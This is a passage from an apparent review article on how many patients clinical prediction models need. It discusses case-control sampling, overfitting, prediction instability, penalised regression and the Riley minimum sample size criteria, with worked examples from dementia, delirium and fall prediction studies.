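where controls are people without the disease. With 1,058 of each, the sum is 0.00189. If Dros and colleagues had trained on all of the roughly 697,000 people without the disease in the training portion, the sum would have been 0.00095. Their one-to-one design therefore gave up about half of the available precision. But a further million controls would have left the sum at 0.00095, because almost all of it now comes from the 1,058 cases. Only more cases could reduce it much further, and doubling them would halve it.

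The same arithmetic applies to the case-finding model. Its disease affects 1 person in 200, so adding more healthy people to the database would help little. When most patients have the outcome, the people without it are the scarce group.

Studies of delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in hospital, show that a dataset with more records can contain fewer events. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies. The median size of the 27 with a reported size was 13,395, although some counted patients and others counted stays. One study of heart surgery had 507 patients and 141 cases of delirium. A study of rehabilitation had 17 times as many records (8,774 stays) but only 125 cases.

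An event count can also overstate how much information a dataset contains. One intensive care study in the same review had 13,395 patients and 12,871 events, because the researchers divided stays into short time windows and counted every window with delirium as an event. One patient with a long episode could contribute many events, which are much less informative than the same number of events from separate patients.

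Of the 29 delirium studies, 12 reported an external AUROC. This is a higher proportion than Yang and colleagues found, but the delirium review also included studies that only tested existing tools.

### Case-control sampling from records

Dros and colleagues used a case-control design, in which researchers compare people who have the disease with a selected group who don't. Six of the 15 primary care studies used this design. A British dementia study had 46,560 people with a dementia code and the same number of controls, while a Swedish study of colorectal cancer had 542 cases and 2,139 controls. *Predicting Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis, a Decade or more Years before Onset* describes a larger US study with 19,473 cases of Alzheimer's disease or other dementia and 111,922 controls.

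The design is valuable when each participant costs money to recruit and examine. With electronic records, the data on everyone else already exist, so the main benefits are faster computing and avoiding the difficulty some algorithms have with rare outcomes. Dros and colleagues chose it to keep the low prevalence from influencing training.

The price is that the predicted risks need rescaling, as in the Brazilian heart failure study, which takes further modelling steps and assumptions according to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*. In the simplest case, the correction multiplies the odds:

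corrected odds = predicted odds × (disease odds in the population ÷ disease odds in the sample)

Suppose the developers train the case-finding model on equal numbers of people with and without the disease. The disease odds are 1 in the sample and 1/199 in the population, so correcting a prediction means multiplying its odds by 1/199. A predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) becomes 0.5%. A predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) becomes about 4.3%, so a GP who saw the uncorrected figure would greatly overestimate the patient's risk.

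This correction assumes that the cases and controls are random samples of the people with and without the disease in one population. Researchers who draw both groups from a single database can usually work out the sampling proportions. If they match controls to cases by age, the simple correction fails, because matching removes the age difference between people with and without the disease. They then have to estimate the effect of age on risk from data outside the matched sample.

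If sampling is random, the proportion of cases in a sample does not affect the AUROC, but it does affect the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The logistic regression for Sjögren's syndrome identified 72.3% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 74.0% of those without it. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 74% of the people it flagged would have the disease. Dros and colleagues avoided this inflated figure by testing the model at the real prevalence, in 116,323 people. It flagged 30,379 of them, about a quarter, and 128 of those flagged had the disease. That is 0.4%, or one in 237, even though the model's AUROC was 0.82. A random forest did little better, with an AUROC of 0.84 and one true case for every 208 people flagged.

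Sampling also makes dataset sizes hard to compare. The figure of 93,120 people for the British dementia study includes only those the researchers selected from a larger database, while the 930,590 for the Sjögren study is the whole database, most of which was not used for training.

### Dementia and the quality of the outcome

Dementia suits case-finding because many people who have it are undiagnosed. Lu, Westworth and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record (EHR)-based prediction models in dementia*, covered 56 studies from a search up to July 2024. The studies contained 461 models or validations, about eight per study, so the number of models is again a poor guide to how many separate groups of patients researchers have examined. Seven of the models (1.5%) had an external validation, and the studies reported almost no calibration results.

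The larger problem is how the studies identified dementia cases. Five of the 54 development studies used clinical diagnostic criteria. The other 49 relied on diagnosis codes, which count people with undiagnosed dementia as not having it. More records of the same kind do not correct this. They let a model estimate more precisely who receives a dementia code, which depends partly on who goes to the doctor and what the doctor records.

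Siette, Kim and Zammit searched slightly later, up to April 2025, and included 50 studies. Nearly half of the data came from primary care, and case-control designs were common. Cognitive and behavioural information contributed most to specificity, the ability to correctly identify people who do not have dementia. Coded records often lack this information, so a smaller dataset that includes it could be more useful than a larger one that does not.

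The number of events also varies greatly between dementia datasets of similar size. *Five-year dementia prediction and decision support system based on real-world data* describes a model from the Johns Hopkins health system in the US, built on 142,175 patients, of whom 2,738 had dementia. The British study had fewer people but 17 times as many cases, because its researchers selected half of the participants for having a dementia code.

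### Falls in research cohorts and in routine records

Fall prediction datasets are typically much larger when they come from existing records than when researchers collect the data themselves. Dormosh, van de Loo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of fall prediction models for community-dwelling older adults*, found 23 models built from research cohorts and seven built from routine data, meaning health records or insurance claims. The median sample size was 1,365 people in the cohort studies and 90,441 in the routine-data studies.

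The larger datasets did not produce clearly better discrimination. Among models with internal validation, the median AUROC was 0.72 for both cohorts and routine data. The range was 0.65 to 0.88 for cohorts and 0.71 to 0.81 for routine data.

The two groups differ in more than size, so this comparison does not show that size is unimportant. The association in the deep learning review is inconclusive for the same reason. Cohort researchers measured balance, gait and physical ability, which strongly predict falls but are often missing from routine records. Models from routine data relied more on illnesses and medication. Large numbers may have compensated for weaker predictors, but the falls review cannot separate the two effects.

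The two groups also predicted slightly different outcomes. About a third of people aged 65 or over fall at least once a year, but in the largest routine dataset, with 265,225 people, the recorded rate was 1.6%. Most falls never reach a medical record because the person does not need treatment or does not mention the fall. A model trained on these data therefore predicts recorded falls, and it counts many people who fell as not having fallen.

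Dormosh and colleagues rated all seven routine-data models and 22 of the 23 cohort models at high risk of bias. The routine-data models did better on statistical analysis but worse on how researchers selected participants and identified falls.

### Patients, events and candidate predictors side by side

The table compares the size of these datasets with the number of predictors their developers considered. The figures for falls are medians across development models. The number of people in the routine group therefore differs from the 90,441 above, which is a median across studies, including one that only validated a model.

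| Models | Patients | Events | Candidate predictors | Events per candidate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2009–2014 | 7,086 | 536 | 21 | 26 (ratio of medians) |
| Yang and colleagues, 2015–2019 | 15,865 | 857 | 46 | 19 (ratio of medians) |
| Falls, 23 cohort models | 1,365 | 337 | 31 | 8.6 (median ratio) |
| Falls, 7 routine-data models | 120,881 | 4,941 | 62 | 76 (median ratio) |
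| Falls, largest routine dataset | 265,225 | 4,361 | 10,198 | 0.4 |
| Sjögren's syndrome, training data | about 2,100 | about 1,058 | 963 | 1.1 |

In the review by Yang and colleagues, the median numbers of patients and candidate predictors both more than doubled between the two periods, but the median number of events rose by only 60%. These medians do not reliably show how the number of events per candidate predictor changed in the typical model. Dividing them gives 26 for the earlier period and 19 for the later one, but the model with the median number of events is probably not the model with the median number of predictors, so the ratio of the medians may differ from the median ratio. The figures also cover different sets of models, because developers reported the number of events for 86% of the later models but the number of candidate predictors for only half.

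A ratio of medians does not reflect how widely the fall models vary in events per candidate predictor, which can be calculated for each model from the numbers Dormosh and colleagues list. For the cohort models, the median number of events divided by the median number of predictors is 10.9, and the median of the individual ratios is modestly lower, at 8.6. However, the individual ratios range from 0.45 to 135, and eight of the 23 models had fewer than five events per candidate predictor.

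In the table, the median routine-data model had nearly 90 times as many people as the median cohort model, but about 15 times as many events and nine times as many events per candidate predictor. Of the 30 fall models, the one with the largest dataset had the fewest events per candidate predictor, because its developers considered more than 10,000 predictors.

Even these ratios are probably too generous, because they count candidate predictors, some of which need more than one parameter.

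## Why does a small sample produce overfitted predictions?

When a dataset has few events per candidate predictor parameter, chance strongly influences the estimated coefficients. The model's predictions reflect these chance patterns, so they are too extreme for new patients.

### How sampling error spreads the predictions

Suppose developers build the long-stay model from 300 admissions, of which 60 (20%) lasted more than seven days. One candidate predictor is arrival on a Tuesday, which has no effect on length of stay. Forty patients arrived on a Tuesday, and eight of them would be expected to have long stays, but by chance 12 did. A logistic regression with this predictor alone gives Tuesday arrivals a risk of 30% (12 of 40) and everyone else a risk of 18.5% (48 of 260). In new patients both groups have a risk of 20%, so the model overestimates the risk for Tuesday arrivals and underestimates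 it for everyone else.

If only four Tuesday arrivals had stayed long, the model would have predicted a 10% risk of a long stay for them and 21.5% for everyone else, so the predictions would again be further apart than the real risks. When a predictor has a real effect, an error can also make its coefficient too small, but across many predictors the errors widen the spread of predictions more than they narrow it.

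The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, does not distinguish such errors from real effects. It picks the coefficients that make the outcomes in the dataset most probable. The true coefficient for Tuesday is zero, but 0.64 fits these 300 admissions better, so the method returns 0.64. The estimates therefore fit the development data better than the true coefficients would and fit new patients worse, which produces optimism. The calibration slope in the development data does not reveal this problem, because it is always exactly 1 for a logistic regression fitted this way.

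A rough formula shows how the number of patients and parameters affects the slope in new patients:

slope ≈ V / (V + E), where E ≈ P × (1/events + 1/non-events)

When the variance of the patients' true log-odds (V) is 1, the AUROC is about 0.75. With 20 parameters (P), 60 long stays and 240 shorter ones, errors in the coefficients add a variance (E) of 0.42, and the calibration slope is about 0.7. Doubling the parameters to 40 lowers the slope to 0.55, while using 3,000 admissions with 20 parameters raises it to 0.96. In very small samples, the actual slope tends to be lower than these estimates because maximum likelihood also exaggerates real effects.

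### What a slope of 0.7 means for a patient

Suppose the long-stay model has a slope of 0.7 in new patients and is correct for those at the average risk of 20%. A predicted risk of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is 2.77 above the log-odds for 20% (−1.39). The real distance is only 0.7 × 2.77 = 1.94. This gives log-odds of 0.55, or a risk of 64%. The same calculation for other patients gives:

| Predicted risk | Observed frequency |
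|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 75% |

Twice as many patients in the 2% group have a long stay as the model predicts, even though the error looks small. This would matter if a hospital used low predictions to exclude patients from discharge planning. If it used a threshold of 30%, it would also select patients with predicted risks of 30% to 35% whose real risk is below the threshold. The AUROC does not reflect these errors, just as it did not when the model doubled every patient's risk.

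### Hidden parameters

A published model may contain eight predictors selected from 40 candidates. If its developers keep predictors with a p-value below 0.05, they will keep about two of every 40 useless candidates by chance. A coefficient must be at least about two standard errors from zero to meet this threshold, so the useless predictors they keep are the ones with the largest estimation errors. Weak but real predictors meet it mostly in samples that exaggerate their effect. The final model therefore contains inflated coefficients, and its list of predictors does not show how many candidates were tested.

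Having few events per candidate parameter makes overfitting likely but not certain. *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer that was built from 754 patients, 191 of whom had cancer. The developers considered 52 parameters, so they had 3.7 events for each. Counting only the 12 predictors in the final model would give a misleading figure of about 16. The model nevertheless had a calibration slope of 1.09 in 312 other patients, with no sign of overfitting, although this estimate is imprecise because only 75 of them had cancer.

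Dropping the weakest predictors does not undo the overfitting that comes from searching a small sample for the best fit. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods* tested this in simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 events and nine predictors. Backward elimination, which removes the weakest predictors one at a time, overfitted about as much as a model that kept all nine.

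Developers also give a model more ways to fit chance patterns when they look at the outcomes before deciding where to divide age into bands, which interactions to include or how deep to grow the trees in a random forest. This happens even when a decision adds no visible coefficient.

### Bootstrap correction and the random split

Bootstrapping estimates how much optimism the model-building process creates. Suppose a model has an apparent AUROC of 0.80. A new model built on the first bootstrap sample has an AUROC of 0.82 in that sample and 0.76 in the original dataset, a difference of 0.06. If the differences average 0.05 over 500 samples, the corrected AUROC is 0.80 minus 0.05, or 0.75.

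The bootstrap correction works only if developers repeat every step, including predictor selection and tuning, in each bootstrap sample. If they choose eight of 40 predictors in the full dataset and then refit only those eight in each sample, they miss the optimism that the selection caused. The original model is still the one intended for patients, and the 500 bootstrap models are used only to evaluate it. The same procedure corrects the calibration slope.

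Many developers split their patients at random, often using 70% to build the model and 30% to test it. This leaves less data for both tasks. Collins and colleagues compared random splitting with other validation methods, using repeated samples from the CRASH-2 trauma data, where about 15% of patients died. With a sample of 200, a 70/30 split leaves about 21 deaths among the 140 patients used for development and about nine among the 60 used for testing. In small samples, the AUROC in the test set varied widely and averaged well below 0.815, the AUROC of the model fitted to the whole trial. Testing on 10% of patients instead of 30% made it vary even more. Bootstrapping used every patient for development and gave the estimates closest to 0.815.

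In very large samples, the apparent, split-sample and bootstrap results are almost the same, so splitting has no benefit either. Splitting also lets developers repeat the split until they get a good result. Collins and colleagues accept a split when a model takes too long to refit hundreds of times, as with deep learning, or when data-sharing rules prevent two databases from being combined. In these cases, both parts of the split need to be very large.

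### The same patient, very different risks

A corrected AUROC or slope describes performance across all patients, not the reliability of one patient's prediction. If two teams each sample 500 admissions from the same hospital and build the long-stay model by the same method, their models can have similar AUROCs but give the same patient risks of 10% and 40%, a problem statisticians call instability.

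Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, used a simulation, where the true risks are known, to measure how much predictions vary from sample to sample. They generated 1,000 datasets of 100 patients from one population and built a model in each, using one real predictor and 10 random noise variables. Predictions for a patient with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. With 385 patients per dataset, enough to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points, the calibration curves became fairly steady but individual predictions still varied greatly. Even with 5,000 patients, predictions for a patient with a true risk of 50% varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

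Developers with one real dataset do not know patients' true risks, but they can measure how much predictions differ between models. Riley and Collins apply each bootstrap model to the original patients and compare its predictions with those of the original model. They call the average absolute difference the mean absolute prediction error, although it measures disagreement between models rather than error relative to the true risks.

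They tried this on GUSTO-I, a dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. Some of the models used all the patients and others a random subset:

| Method | Patients (deaths) | Candidate parameters | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 7 | 3.0 |
| Logistic regression | 752 (53) | 27, of which 20 noise | 3.8 |
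| Lasso (a penalised regression) | 752 (53) | 27, of which 20 noise | 2.9 |
| Lasso | 752 (53) | 7 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 (53) | 7 | 4.7 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 (53) | 7 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, shallow trees, 300 patients held back for recalibration | 752 (53) | 7 | 4.5 |

For some patients, the gaps are much larger than average. With 300 patients in the dataset, the bootstrap models could give someone with a predicted risk of 50% any risk from 10% to 80%. Riley and Collins calculated a minimum sample of 752 for seven predictors, but even at that size, patients with a predicted risk of 40% from the lasso had a 95% range of about 20% to 60%.

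The random forests' default settings allowed trees of unlimited depth, and limiting the trees to three levels cut the average gap by more than half. Tuning the settings automatically on the data made the predictions less stable than either fixed setting did. Holding back 300 patients to recalibrate the forest more than doubled the gap, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

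In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a lasso model from 500 GUSTO-I patients, 35 of whom died. Its apparent AUROC was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of a model built from all 40,830 patients. In the bootstrap models, 95% of AUROCs lay between 0.77 and 0.82, so discrimination looked stable. But for a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the bootstrap models gave predictions from about 0% to 80%, compared with 15% to 25% with the full dataset. The AUROC is steadier because it averages over every pair of patients, and most pairs stay in the same order when some predictions change.

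Whether instability matters depends on the treatment decision. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, a patient will be treated whether their predicted risk is 30% or 90%. But with the 500-patient model, some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the 10% threshold in another model. Their treatment would depend partly on which 500 people happened to be in the dataset.

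### What a larger sample cannot settle

Training a model on more patients makes its predictions vary less from sample to sample, but does much less to reduce the variation that comes from choices on which competent developers might differ. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of variation in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the type of model, the definitions of some predictors, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients. This gave 594 scenarios, and they repeated each on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models at each sample size. They then used every model to estimate the risk for the same 100 patients.

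When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's predictions spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything else varied too, the span was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 with 10,000. At a treatment threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models trained on 10,000 patients led to a different treatment decision for a given patient than the majority did.

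The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, but it ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 across the full set of models trained on 10,000 patients, so some of the disagreement came from weaker models. Cancer was also common, at 37% of patients, which produces wider spans than a rare outcome would. The larger training samples were synthetic, generated from 1,022 real patients. Some of the variation also came from differences between hospitals, which are a separate problem from sample size.

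A model can improve results across a population even if another equally good model would give many individuals a different risk. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that doctors should treat a predicted risk as one input to a discussion with the patient, not as a precise personal figure. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern in deep vein thrombosis, where models that perform about equally well give highly varying individual predictions.

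### Does penalised regression solve the problem?

Modern methods aim to correct overfitting by shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero and predictions towards the average risk. The simplest version multiplies every coefficient by one factor, S, and re-estimates the intercept. If the long-stay model has a calibration slope of 0.7 in new patients, an S of 0.7 would bring the slope to 1.

Developers do not know that slope in advance, so they have to estimate S from the development data. They can use the bootstrap-corrected slope or a formula:

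S = (χ² − P) / χ²

Here χ² measures how much better the model fits than one with no predictors, and P is the number of candidate parameters. If χ² is 67 and the developers considered 20 parameters, S is 0.70. If they count only the eight they kept, S is 0.88, but the model is still overfitted.

Penalised regression shrinks the coefficients during fitting by maximising the log-likelihood minus λ times a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, while the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which can set some of them to exactly zero. Developers usually choose the tuning parameter λ by cross-validation.

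Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, argue that a small dataset gives a poor estimate of how much shrinkage a model needs. They therefore argue against relying on an earlier study's suggestion that ridge or lasso might, with care, produce a usable model from as few as 2.5 events per variable. In a model of blood pressure with seven predictors, the estimated shrinkage factor S was 0.94 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.18) with 262 patients and 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21) with 50. The data from the 50 patients were therefore compatible with shrinking the coefficients by more than half or not at all. In simulations with 20 predictors, some methods produced calibration slopes from about 0 to 5 at the smallest sample sizes.

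Van Calster and colleagues simulated 60 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets in each. Shrinkage brought the slope closer to 1 on average, but usually made it more variable from one dataset to the next. Most methods also tended to shrink less in the datasets that needed more shrinkage. The formula for S may explain this. When chance makes the predictors look strong, χ² is high and S is close to 1, so the method shrinks least in the samples that exaggerate the effects most. Firth's correction, a mild form of shrinkage with no tuning parameter, avoided this problem but removed only a little of the overfitting.

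Better estimation of λ can solve only part of this problem. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) simulated an "oracle" that used every patient's true risk to select the best λ for each dataset. The selected values still varied substantially, because the right amount of shrinkage differs from sample to sample.

The case for penalisation is stronger in larger datasets. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (Martin, Riley and colleagues, 2021) simulated datasets of the recommended minimum size. In one scenario, unpenalised models had a median calibration slope of 0.87, with 95% of slopes between 0.68 and 1.12. The lasso moved the median to 1.01 but widened the range to 0.77–1.42.

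The contrast was similar in real intensive care records from MIMIC-III, using 23 candidate parameters to predict death in hospital. With 28,859 patients, the unpenalised model's corrected slope was 0.99 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.03). With a random sample of 2,590, the recommended minimum, it was 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05). The lasso raised the smaller sample's slope to 0.98, but the interval was nearly as wide (0.83 to 1.12). The AUROC was 0.74 in every case.

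These analyses used complete data, but health records are rarely complete. In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) found that missing predictor values often lowered the expected slope below 0.9, even at the recommended sample size.

The best evidence for penalisation comes from *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2024). They noticed that standard 10-fold cross-validation chooses the penalty strength λ using models built on 90% of the patients. Smaller samples need more shrinkage, so the chosen λ is too large for the full dataset. They therefore draw a bootstrap sample large enough for each cross-validation model to use as many patients as the original dataset contains. They repeat this about 100 times and choose the λ that performs best on average.

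In Pavlou and colleagues' main simulation, the recommended sample size was 900 patients. At that size, 46% of unpenalised models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with about 65% of ridge and lasso models with the new tuning. With 680 patients, the figures were 35% and 53%. Multiplying all coefficients by a bootstrap estimate of S worked about as well as the new tuning. Because roughly a third of the models still fell outside that range at the recommended size, Pavlou and colleagues advise developers to use the new tuning in addition to an adequate sample.

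Another option is to average the predictions of many bootstrap models, as random forests do. This reduces instability but does not eliminate it, and the combined model is harder to interpret. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a way to make a single model more stable instead, so that its predictions remain explainable.

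When a dataset is too small, Van Calster and colleagues recommend finding more patients or, where clinically acceptable, shortening the list of candidate predictors before the analysis begins. If neither is possible, they advise against building the model.

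## How many patients are needed to develop a model?

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is, how many candidate predictor parameters the developers consider, and how well the model is likely to predict. For many years, researchers who justified their sample size usually relied on the rule of thumb of at least 10 events per variable, which doesn't account for expected performance.

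### The rule of ten

Under this rule, the long-stay model needs 300 events if 30 candidate parameters are considered. One admission in five is a long stay, so that means 1,500 admissions. The case-finding model, for a disease that affects 1 person in 200, would need 60,000 records to provide the same number of events.

The rule comes from simulation studies in the 1990s, most famously one by Peduzzi and colleagues in 1996. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) points out that these studies mainly assessed the bias and precision of coefficients, not the accuracy of predicted risks. Other researchers have since proposed minimums of five to 50 events per variable.

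In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) asked why three large simulation studies had reached different conclusions about the minimum number of events per variable. Peduzzi and colleagues found no major problems above 10 events per variable. Vittinghoff and McCulloch found severe problems mainly between 2 and 4, and considered a minimum of 10 too strict. Courvoisier and colleagues found substantial problems even above 10.

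Part of the explanation is separation, which occurs when a predictor, or a combination of predictors, perfectly divides patients with the outcome from those without it. If all 12 nursing home patients in a small sample had long stays, for example, maximum likelihood would have no finite estimate for the nursing home coefficient, because a larger value would always fit better. Researchers running simulations usually discarded such datasets but used different tests to detect them. The discarded datasets had the strongest apparent effects, so the choice of test could change the result.

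Van Smeden and colleagues then simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets in each. In scenarios with six to 10 events per variable, maximum likelihood exaggerated the coefficient they studied by 8.4% on average and by 31% in the worst case. The size of the bias also depended on the total number of patients, the number of variables and the strength of the effect, so no fixed number of events per variable could guarantee accurate coefficients.

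Researchers also misapply the rule by counting only the variables left after selection. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting diabetic foot ulcer risk* considered 34 variables and calculated that it needed 1,241 patients. The study then used the lasso to cut the list to eight variables, repeated the calculation, and got 292, fewer than the 547 patients it had. About 150 of those patients had an ulcer, which is 4.4 events for each of the 34 candidates.

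*Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* describes a different mistake, in which the researchers planned for 10 patients, instead of 10 events, per variable. Only 18 of their 115 patients had the outcome, which left three events for each of the six variables in the model. They acknowledged the error and presented the model as exploratory.

### Four criteria for a yes-or-no outcome

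*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed ratio with a calculation for each planned model. The method has three criteria for a yes-or-no outcome, and the 2020 guidance adds a fourth, for the average error in predicted risks. Developers work out how many patients each criterion requires and use the largest number.

In the formulas below, n is the number of patients, φ is the proportion who have the outcome, and P is the number of candidate predictor parameters.

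**A precise overall risk.** The sample should be large enough to estimate the average risk within a margin of error d, usually 0.05:

n = (1.96 / d)² × φ(1 − φ)

A model that fails this criterion cannot reliably predict even the average risk. If 20% of patients have the outcome, meeting the criterion requires 246 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 25% for that proportion.

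**A small error in predicted risks.** This criterion limits m, the average absolute difference between patients' predicted and true risks, usually to 0.05. Van Smeden and other colleagues fitted a formula to simulations, in which the true risks are known:

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln P − ln m) / 0.544]

With 10 parameters and an outcome in 30% of patients, the result is 461. The formula is intended for 30 parameters or fewer.

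**An expected shrinkage of at least 0.9** usually requires the most patients. The shrinkage factor from the previous section, S = (χ² − P) / χ², equals 1 − P/χ², so for S to reach 0.9, χ² must be 10 times the number of parameters, P.

The next step is to estimate how much each patient adds to χ², which depends on how well the model fits. Riley and colleagues measure fit with the Cox-Snell R², a version of R² that also works for logistic regression. It is linked to χ² by

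χ² = −n ln(1 − R²ₐₚₚ)

where R²ₐₚₚ is the apparent value, measured in the development data. Overfitting makes this value too high. If R² is the value expected in new patients, the apparent value is approximately R²/S. Substituting that into the equation and rearranging gives the sample size:

n = P / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)]

For 20 parameters, an R² of 0.1 and an S of 0.9, the answer is 1,698 patients.

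**Small optimism in R².** For a yes-or-no outcome, the Cox-Snell R² cannot reach 1. Its maximum depends on how common the outcome is:

max R² = 1 − [φ^φ × (1 − φ)^(1 − φ)]²

The maximum is 0.75 when half of patients have the outcome, 0.63 when 20% do and 0.11 when 1% do. Dividing R² by its maximum gives Nagelkerke's R², which runs from 0 to 1. The criterion is that the apparent Nagelkerke R² should exceed the value in new patients by no more than δ, usually 0.05. According to *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model using Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2022), this holds when

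S ≥ R² / (R² + δ × max R²)

Developers put the smallest S that meets this condition into the sample size formula. With the usual δ, the condition requires an S above the 0.9 target only if the expected Nagelkerke R² is above 0.45.

Developers must specify R² before building the model. Riley and colleagues recommend taking it from an earlier model of the same outcome in a similar population, after correcting for optimism. If no such model exists, they suggest assuming that R² is 15% of its maximum. A free package for R and Stata, pmsampsize, calculates every criterion except the average error in predicted risks. The manual by Ensor (2023), *Sample Size for Development of a Prediction Model*, explains how to enter an earlier model's AUROC if its R² was not published.

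### The long-stay and case-finding models

Suppose each model has 30 candidate parameters and an assumed R² of 15% of its maximum. The maximum is 0.632 for the long-stay model and 0.061 for the case-finding model, so the assumed values are 0.095 and 0.0092.

| Criterion | Long-stay model (20% have the outcome) | Case-finding model (0.5% have the outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk within 5 percentage points | 246 | 8 |
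| Average error of 5 percentage points or less | 1,052 | 182 |
| Optimism in Nagelkerke's R² of 0.05 or less | 888 | 9,774 |
| Expected shrinkage of at least 0.9 | 2,694 | 29,350 |
| Events at the largest of these sizes | 539 | 147 |
| Events per parameter at that size | 18 | 4.9 |

With 30 parameters, χ² must reach 300. For the long-stay model, each admission adds about 0.111 to χ², so it needs 2,694 admissions, or about 90 per parameter. For the case-finding model, each record adds only about 0.0102, so it needs about 978 records per parameter. In their study of missing data, Martin, Bladon and colleagues made the same assumptions as for the long-stay model but with 10 parameters, and got a minimum of 897, which is also about 90 per parameter.

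Compared with these results, the rule of ten gives too few long-stay admissions (1,500) and about twice as many case-finding records as necessary (60,000). Published examples vary as widely. Riley and colleagues calculated a minimum of 4.8 events per parameter for a model to diagnose Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, and 23 for a model of recurrent blood clots.

The figure of 4.9 events per parameter for the case-finding model may be too low, because assuming an R² of 15% of the maximum is more optimistic when the outcome is rare. That R² corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.72 for the long-stay model but 0.83 for the case-finding model. If the case-finding model reached an AUROC of only 0.72, its R² would be about 5.5% of the maximum and it would need about 80,000 records, or 13 events per parameter. The rule of ten would then give too few records instead of too many.

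The usual margins of five percentage points are also far too loose for a rare disease. At a prevalence of 0.5%, eight records meet the first criterion only because the margin is 10 times the prevalence. Developers need to set a tighter one. With 29,350 records, they could estimate that prevalence to within about 0.08 percentage points.

Researchers who use electronic records often have a fixed dataset, so they can reverse the calculation to find how many parameters the data will support. On the same assumptions, 10,000 records are enough for 111 parameters in the long-stay model but only 10 in the case-finding model. If the list of candidate predictors is too long, Riley and colleagues recommend shortening it without looking at how each predictor relates to the outcome.

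The median datasets in the reviews look adequate for some models and small for others. If 20% of patients had long stays, the median of 53,211 records for all admissions would support about 590 parameters, but the median of 1,165 for general surgery would support 12. For 2015–2019, Yang and colleagues found medians of 15,865 patients, 857 events and 46 candidate predictors. A model with these figures would need about 7,800 patients if each predictor had one parameter. However, a quarter of the models had 199 events or fewer, enough for at most about 21 parameters at the same outcome frequency.

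A hospital that already has a suitable model may need far fewer patients. If it keeps the model's coefficients and re-estimates only the intercept, Riley and colleagues require only enough patients to estimate the overall risk precisely. That takes 246 patients when 20% have the outcome.

### Predicting the number of days

A model that predicts length of stay in days has a continuous outcome, so every patient contributes information and there are no events to count. The companion article by Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), which shares its main title with the 2018 article, sets four criteria for linear regression:

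- The expected shrinkage factor is at least 0.9.
- The apparent R² exceeds the value in new patients by no more than 0.05.
- The estimated standard deviation of the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, is within 10% of the true value.
- The estimate of the average outcome is precise, usually to within 10%.

Suppose the developers consider 30 parameters and expect to explain 20% of the variation in length of stay. Limiting shrinkage requires about 1,120 patients. The optimism criterion requires 481, from the formula 1 + P(1 − R²)/0.05, and the residual criterion requires 234 + P, or 264. If the average stay is five days with a standard deviation of seven, estimating the average to within 10% requires about 600. The minimum sample size is the largest of these numbers, about 1,120.

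A weaker model needs many more patients. The intensive care model mentioned earlier explained less than 4% of the variation in length of stay. If developers expected an R² of 0.04 from their 30 parameters, they would need about 6,120 patients. By contrast, Riley and colleagues considered a model of children's fat-free mass with 20 parameters and an R² of 0.9. It needed only 68 patients to limit overfitting but 254 to meet the residual criterion, so the minimum was 254.

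These calculations are less reliable for length of stay than for an outcome such as fat-free mass, because a few very long stays can strongly influence a linear regression. Developers who model the logarithm of days to reduce this influence also need to express the expected R², mean and standard deviation on the log scale.

### How often do published models have enough patients?

*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examined 119 studies published in July 2020. All used logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and most used existing data. Nine studies (8%) justified their sample size. Four of these used the rule of ten events per variable, and one used five.

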